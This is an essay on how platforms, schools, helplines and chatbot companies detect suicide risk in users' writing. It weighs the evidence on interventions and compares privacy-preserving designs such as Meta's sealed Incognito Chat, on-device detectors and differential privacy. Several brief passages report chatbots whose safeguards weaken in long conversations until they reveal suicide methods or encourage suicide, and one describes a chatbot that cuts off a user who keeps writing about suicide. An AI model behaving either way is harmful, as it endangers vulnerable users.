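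Facebook was scanning users' writing for suicide risk before chatbot companies did. It began testing software on American users' posts in March 2017, and that November it extended the system to live video and most of the world. The software scored the text of a post along with the comments beneath it, since friends who write "Are you OK?" have often noticed a problem. Trained reviewers read the high-scoring posts and could show the user a list of helplines or, if the danger seemed immediate, call the local emergency services.

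Facebook published almost nothing about what happened to the people it reached. It reported more than 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017, and a year later Mark Zuckerberg put the total at about 3,500 people in twelve months. Its engineers explained how the classifier worked, and a paper by its staff, *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (de Andrade and colleagues, 2018), discussed where to set the threshold. None of these accounts included the share of visits that found someone in danger or how people fared afterwards.

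The New York Times reported in December 2018 that Facebook had helped police in South Carolina find a man who was broadcasting a suicide attempt. In another case reported in the press, a woman told the officer at her door that she wasn't suicidal, but he said she had to go to hospital anyway, either voluntarily or in police custody.

Facebook left out the European Union because of its restrictions on health data. In 2020 it introduced a reduced version on Facebook and Instagram in the EU and Britain. The software could hide or remove posts about self-harm, but it didn't pass them to reviewers who might call for help, and the company again cited privacy law. Comparing Europe with places where detection could lead to a police visit might have shown whether those visits saved lives, but Facebook doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

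### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans runs one of the world's best-known helplines, but its reputation didn't protect it when it tried scanning tweets. On 29 October 2014 it launched Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter users. Anyone could sign up to have the app scan the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the follower suggestions for offering support.

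The app scanned people's tweets without their agreement and didn't tell them about the alerts. About 3,000 people signed up within days, which let it monitor hundreds of thousands of accounts. Many of the critics had mental health problems themselves. They pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when someone was at their lowest, and some said they would stop tweeting about how they felt.

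Samaritans correctly answered that the tweets were already public, but people who post for whoever happens to be reading don't expect a system to pick out their worst moments and send them to a particular follower. The charity suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launch, and closed it permanently the following March. The UK's data protection regulator had also concluded that the app probably broke the law. The app didn't run long enough to show whether the alerts helped anyone.

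### Monitoring in schools

American schools have much longer experience with this kind of monitoring. Gaggle, the best-known monitoring company, scans the writing of about six million students in their school accounts. Its staff check what the software flags, then alert the school or, in some urgent cases, the police.

Some alerts do bring help to a child in time. The New York Times reported in December 2024 on a 16-year-old in Neosho, Missouri, who messaged a friend that she planned to kill herself. The monitoring program GoGuardian Beacon flagged the message, and a police officer woke her mother in the night. The girl had already begun an attempt, and her mother got her to the hospital.

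The totals that companies advertise are less convincing. Gaggle claimed to have saved 722 lives in the 2018–19 school year, when it monitored about five million pupils. School-age children in the United States die by suicide at a rate of roughly 4 per 100,000 a year, so a group that size would normally have about 200 deaths. Gaggle can't have prevented 722 deaths unless its pupils were at several times the normal risk. It was probably counting serious warnings, many of which would not have ended in a death. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND interviewed school staff for *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023). Staff described pupils they would otherwise have missed, but the researchers found hardly any evidence on whether the programs reduce suicide.

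False alarms are common even after human review. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, the Associated Press reported in August 2025. More than 200 of those came from homework. A false alarm can also bring police to a family's home at night, as happened over a poem a 17-year-old had written years earlier.

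Some pupils faced more serious consequences. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl who had made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan. The police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary examinations under the state's mental health law. Nobody has published how those children fared. The Pittsburgh findings come from adults, but they are a reason to study outcomes for children too.

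An alert can also reveal something other than the danger. The school district in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle after its board heard that an alert had outed a pupil to a family who might not be supportive. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights campaign group, 29% of LGBTQ+ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Many of them could have had the same well-known case in mind, so the share of pupils outed may be much lower.

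Pupils also adjust to the monitoring. In the group's 2021 survey, 58% of pupils at monitored schools agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because of it, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Anyone with a phone can easily avoid using a school account. The children the programs still catch are those who forget about the monitoring, don't know about it, have no other device, or perhaps want somebody to notice.

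### Crisis Text Line

People can also lose trust in a service that never sends anyone to their home. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer texts from people in distress. In January 2022 Politico revealed that it had been sharing data from those conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had created to sell customer-service software. The charity had removed names and other identifying details, and its terms of service mentioned the arrangement.

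Volunteers, privacy groups and a member of the Federal Communications Commission objected, and within days the charity stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete it. Nobody showed that the sharing had exposed any individual. People were angry that texts sent in a crisis were being used to improve sales calls, even if the terms allowed it. Chatbot companies that train their software on flagged conversations risk a similar reaction, even though detecting crises is a much better purpose. The charity didn't report whether fewer people texted afterwards, so the damage to its main work is unknown.

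### The case for stepping in anyway

The strongest argument for intervening is that a suicidal crisis can pass and the person can live a long life afterward. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, in many cases decades later. If a phone call interrupts a crisis in the same way, it may prevent a death rather than postpone it.

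The acute phase of a suicidal crisis can be very short. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people who had survived a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had acted within ten minutes of first thinking about it. This supports responding at once but weakens the case for human review. Even a review within OpenAI's one-hour target would come too late for many of these people, whereas an automated reply could reach them in time.

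Human intervention can help more in slower crises such as Sophie Rottenberg's, which lasted for months. Only OpenAI had the evidence to raise the alarm. Her therapist never heard it, so the fact that clinicians also predict suicide poorly doesn't answer this concern. The Raines likewise ask why nobody acted if OpenAI's own system flagged hundreds of their son's messages, and few parents could accept that it was to protect his privacy.

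But most of the families who ask this question would have helped, and a reviewer can't assume that every family would. If a boy writes that he wants to die because his father will throw him out for being gay, alerting the father could get him thrown out. Even if the alert mentions only self-harm, the father may demand to see the chat. Bereaved parents can also tell a court or a newspaper what happened when no one alerted them, while a teenager made homeless by an alert is much less likely to be heard.

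Companies could measure some of this by comparing similar people who received different responses, as in the Pittsburgh study. For example, they could compare users whom reviewers judged just serious enough for an alert with users who fell just short. To do this properly, they would have to find out what happened to both groups months later, including people nobody had contacted. That would require either the users' consent or further monitoring of them.

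## Can crises be noticed with less exposure?

A chatbot can respond to a suicidal user without telling anyone else, and some designs make it technically hard for the company to find out. But the less the company can see, the more the user's safety depends on the chatbot's reply and on whether the user acts on it.

### Replying without a flag

The simplest design leaves the response to the model already in the conversation. If someone writes, "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas," the model can ask what they mean, show a crisis line's number and offer to help them write to a friend. No separate system scores the message or marks the account, so no reviewer opens the chat and there is no suicide flag for a lawyer to request. The company still stores the chat under its usual retention rules.

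A model can ask a follow-up question, which a classifier can't, but this design works only while the model stays reliable. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* warns that safeguards can weaken during long interactions, and that chatbots have then revealed suicide methods or encouraged suicide. Without a second system to check the conversation, the company might never learn that its model had failed. The design would also miss most mania, because a model with no record of earlier conversations can't compare tonight's message with last month's.

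### Detection on the user's device

A classifier could instead run on the user's phone or laptop. It might only show help on the screen and send nothing to anyone, in which case it could keep weeks of history on the device and look for slow changes in sleep or mood without giving the company any of it. Another version might report what it found to the company, a relative or the police.

A detector that reports what it finds resembles client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device searches their files or messages for forbidden material. In August 2021, Apple proposed a version that would check photos for known images of child abuse as people backed them up. That October, 14 security researchers argued against the whole approach in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They found no design that would substantially help the police without unduly endangering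 law-abiding people.

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A scanner on the phone reads the message before it is encrypted, so encryption no longer keeps the content private. Abelson and colleagues therefore regard scanning everyone's devices as mass interception. They argue that only the operator's policy limits the search to one kind of material, and that governments will press to widen it. Users can't check what the software is looking for. The scanner also gives attackers, from hostile states to a user's partner, something new to exploit, while knowledgeable criminals can evade it.

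The point about encryption mostly doesn't apply to ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI runs the model and so already receives the text. It applies fully if the model runs on the user's phone or on hardware the provider can't read, because a scanner that sent reports from there would undo the protection. Abelson and colleagues treat any system intended as a private space the same way as the user's own device, whatever technology it uses.

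They also note that companies scanning their own servers mostly search material that people share, not material only one account holder can see. That makes server scanning easier to accept on a social network than in a chatbot, where a conversation usually belongs to one account.

Any design with a classifier could be expanded to detect other things. A company could retrain a suicide detector to look for drug use or plans for an abortion, and users would see only another software update. The danger from partners may be worse for crisis detection than for photo scanning, because an abusive partner with access to the phone could find a record of when the user was in crisis. Evasion is less of a concern, since a suicidal person usually isn't trying to avoid detection, though some would hide their thoughts from a detector that reported them.

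A detector that runs on the user's phone and only shows them help, without reporting to anyone, avoids most of these objections. Abelson and colleagues contrast client-side scanning with antivirus programs and ad blockers, which work for the device's owner, as this detector would. It should stay inside the chatbot app, because a detector for the whole phone would also read messages to friends. Its main weakness is probably accuracy, because a phone can run only a fairly small model and the company couldn't see its mistakes to correct them.

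### How WhatsApp's sealed chat works

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its chatbot, Meta AI, in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls Incognito Chat the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise".

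Large models need powerful servers, and a server normally has to decrypt a message to answer it. Meta does this inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including Meta's own administrators. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes the steps:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running genuine WhatsApp software without identifying the user.
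2. It connects through another company's relay, currently Fastly's, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta's systems then choose a server without knowing whose request it is, so an insider can't easily send one person's chats to a compromised machine.
3. The server's AMD processor signs a report containing a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The phone checks the signature and confirms that Cloudflare, a separate company, has entered that fingerprint in a log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
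4. The phone encrypts the message with a key that only it and the chosen server hold, and the server encrypts its reply.
5. The server keeps nothing afterwards. To continue the conversation, the phone sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

Some information still gets out. WhatsApp can see that someone opened an incognito chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). If the chatbot needs recent information, it sends search terms of up to 100 characters through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a search for suicide support in a small village might still hint at who sent it. Users can turn web search off.

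Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the security company's audit of the underlying system before its launch, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after the processor had fingerprinted the server's software. A malicious employee could have used those settings to run a program that copied every message, and the phone's checks would still have passed. In another, an attacker who broke into a server just once could have reused its signed report indefinitely on a fake server. Meta now puts a random value from the phone into each report, so an old one no longer works.

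Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. NCC Group (2025), another security company, reviewed the service as used to summarise WhatsApp messages. It concluded that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's security features, which have "imperfect track records".

Outside researchers can inspect the programs that run on the servers, but Meta keeps the models and their instructions private. Researchers can therefore check where a suicidal person's message goes, but not how Meta has instructed the model to handle it. To find that out, they would have to test the chatbot by talking to it.

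### What a sealed chatbot can still do

Sealing the hardware keeps staff out, but software inside it can still detect a crisis. Meta says some models in its system may classify messages, and it designed the system so that staff can't work out the results, even from the amount of data passing between the models. The chatbot can respond to a suicidal message, but it can't flag the message to a reviewer.

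Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely" (Chan, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, 2026). Ending the conversation makes sense when someone keeps asking how to build a bomb, but someone who keeps writing about suicide could lose the only conversation they are having about it, and nobody else would know.

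*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* raises the main objection, that a provider that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm. If Sophie Rottenberg had used a sealed chatbot, OpenAI could not have warned her parents even if it had wanted to. Her parents might also never have learned what she had written.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, raised this problem of evidence in a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. He thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private, but worries that nobody could hold the company accountable for the answers. If the messages have disappeared, a family can't show that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. WhatsApp lets users export a record of what the sealed system processed, but the feature is off by default and blanks out messages that are no longer available.

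If chats are sealed so that staff cannot read them, the loss of evidence is a more certain harm than the loss of intervention. Families have already used chat logs to show what chatbots told their relatives, but no company has shown that its alerts help the people they concern. Sealing might also let chatbots reach people who would say nothing if staff could read their chats.

### Alerts that bypass the company

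If a user has named a contact in advance, the company normally alerts that person in a crisis, as with Trusted Contact. The user's phone could send the alert instead, so the company would never have to learn what prompted it. The user would choose the contact and the wording while well, and would have a few minutes to cancel before the phone sent the message.

This would also remove the reviewer, who at OpenAI can catch jokes and misunderstandings before a notification goes out. If only 12% of flags were right, as in the earlier example, a contact would get about seven false alarms for each real one and might soon ignore them. A controlling partner could also insist on being the contact and use the alerts to monitor the user, so users would need a way to remove a contact without the contact finding out.

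### Counting crises without identifying anyone

A company may want only a total, either to see whether a new model handles crises better or to file the annual count that California will require. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner devised randomised response, a way for surveys to estimate a total without revealing any one person's true answer.

Suppose the classifier on each phone ends the week with a yes or a no. The phone flips a virtual coin. On heads, it reports the true answer. On tails, it flips again and reports yes for heads and no for tails. If a share *p* of users have a true yes, the company should expect this share of yes reports:

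¼ + ½*p*

It can estimate *p* by subtracting a quarter from the share of yes reports and doubling the result. One person's reported yes reveals very little. If the true answer is yes for 0.15% of users, a reported yes raises the chance that it is yes for that person to only about 0.45%.

The method needs a lot of users. With a million reports, the typical error is about 0.09 percentage points, more than half of the 0.15%. With 100 million, it falls to about 0.009 points.

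Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, turns this idea into a general guarantee. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the coin example, a phone reports yes with probability ¾ if the true answer is yes and ¼ if it is no. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

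Sealed hardware allows a more accurate method, in which the server counts the true answers and adds a small random number to the total before releasing it. With ε at 1 and one answer per user, this typically changes the total by only one or two. Meta's sealed servers already export numerical counters, such as numbers of requests and errors, so they could probably export a weekly count of crisis notices too.

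Neither method corrects the classifier's own mistakes. Among 1.2 billion users, a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99% would add 1.2 million false flags, equal to two-thirds of the 1.8 million suicidal users in the earlier example. Publishing figures for small groups is also risky, since a count for one school could lead people to search for the pupil. Each new release of figures also weakens the privacy guarantee a little, so the company needs an overall limit.

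The table compares these designs with ordinary scanning.

| Design | Who learns of a possible crisis | What remains | What it may miss | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | The user | The ordinary chat log | Remarks the model misreads; slow changes | Anyone who gets the log can search it |
| Silent detector on the device | The user | History on the device | Indirect remarks | A partner could read it; an update could make it report |
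| Sealed hardware | The user | Nothing on the server | People who need someone else to step in | An attacker could exploit a flaw; bad replies leave little evidence |
| Named contact | The contact and any reviewers | The alert and any review record | People who name nobody | A controlling partner could demand the role |
| Counting only | Nobody | A total | Every individual in danger | Small-group figures could expose someone |
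| Scanning with human review | Staff and anyone they tell | The chat, flag and score | People who hide their thoughts | The company, a court or a thief could reuse the flags |

### Rules for companies that read conversations

Companies that keep reading users' conversations can still limit the harm. They can start by setting a separate threshold for each response. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of responding to a real crisis and *H* the harm of responding to a false one. A response is worthwhile on average when:

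*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If an unnecessary banner does a thousandth as much harm as a needed one does good, showing banners is worthwhile even if only 0.1% of flags are right. If a needless human review does a tenth as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is about 9%. If a mistaken police visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is 50%. These ratios are illustrative, and people will disagree about them. But *B* must reflect how likely the response is to work, so weak evidence that police visits help is a reason to set their threshold higher.

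Reviewers could first see only the flagged message and a few lines around it, with names hidden, and record a reason before opening more. The excerpt should include the chatbot's replies, because the user's messages alone can be misleading. Cheon and colleagues would require companies to send the police no more than necessary, and the same rule makes sense for what staff see.

The company could delete flags as soon as a reviewer dismisses them, and other flags soon after the case closes. Before deleting a flag, it could give the user a copy to preserve evidence for them and their family. Some users would need to be able to refuse the copy, because a partner might find it.

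The company should also keep flags out of advertising, model training and unrelated decisions about accounts. A written policy can require this, but the company can change the policy. Meta said in October 2025 that it would use people's chats with its AI to personalise ads, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), but it can't do that with conversations it is unable to read.

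Once any danger has passed, the company should tell users that someone read their chat, what that reviewer decided and who else it told. The notice should explain how to appeal to a different reviewer, who could correct or delete the flag even if the company had taken no action against the account.

Companies should also publish how many conversations they flag, review and report, and how many of those flags reviewers judge to be wrong. Missed crises are much harder to count. In the earlier example, about one in 6,600 of the users the classifier doesn't flag is suicidal (180,000 of nearly 1.2 billion). To find ten of them in a random sample, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 66,000 people. A company should do this only with volunteers, who may not be typical users.

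### One message in three designs

Suppose a 16-year-old whose parents supervise her account writes to Meta AI, "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas." She may be going to stay with her grandmother in Spain, or she may be thinking about killing herself.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) explains that Meta's software looks for signs of risk in a teenager's ordinary chats and can alert her parents. Manx Radio's *Meta to alert parents if teenagers ask Instagram AI chatbot about suicide* reports that an employee reads the chat if the software flags a remark, and that Meta alerts the parents even if her meaning is unclear. Her parents can then sit with her that night if she is in danger, but if she only meant that she was going to Spain, a stranger has read her chat and her parents have been frightened. The system misses a teenager in danger if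 the software takes her remark literally, or if she has stopped writing such things in case her parents find out.

If Meta lets her open an incognito chat, the chatbot can ask there whether she will be away. If she says yes, nobody else learns of the exchange. If she says she wants to die, the chatbot can give her a crisis line's number and urge her to tell an adult. If she then closes the chat without contacting the line or telling an adult, the messages disappear and her parents hear nothing.

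A detector on her phone can compare the remark with her recent chats without sending them anywhere. It prompts her to say whether she is safe and gives her 15 minutes to cancel an alert to her aunt, her chosen contact. If she is in danger and doesn't cancel, her aunt gets a message asking her to call, and neither Meta nor her parents learn of it. If she cancels, nobody is alerted, as in the incognito chat. If she is safe but misses the prompt while packing for Spain, her aunt gets a false alarm.
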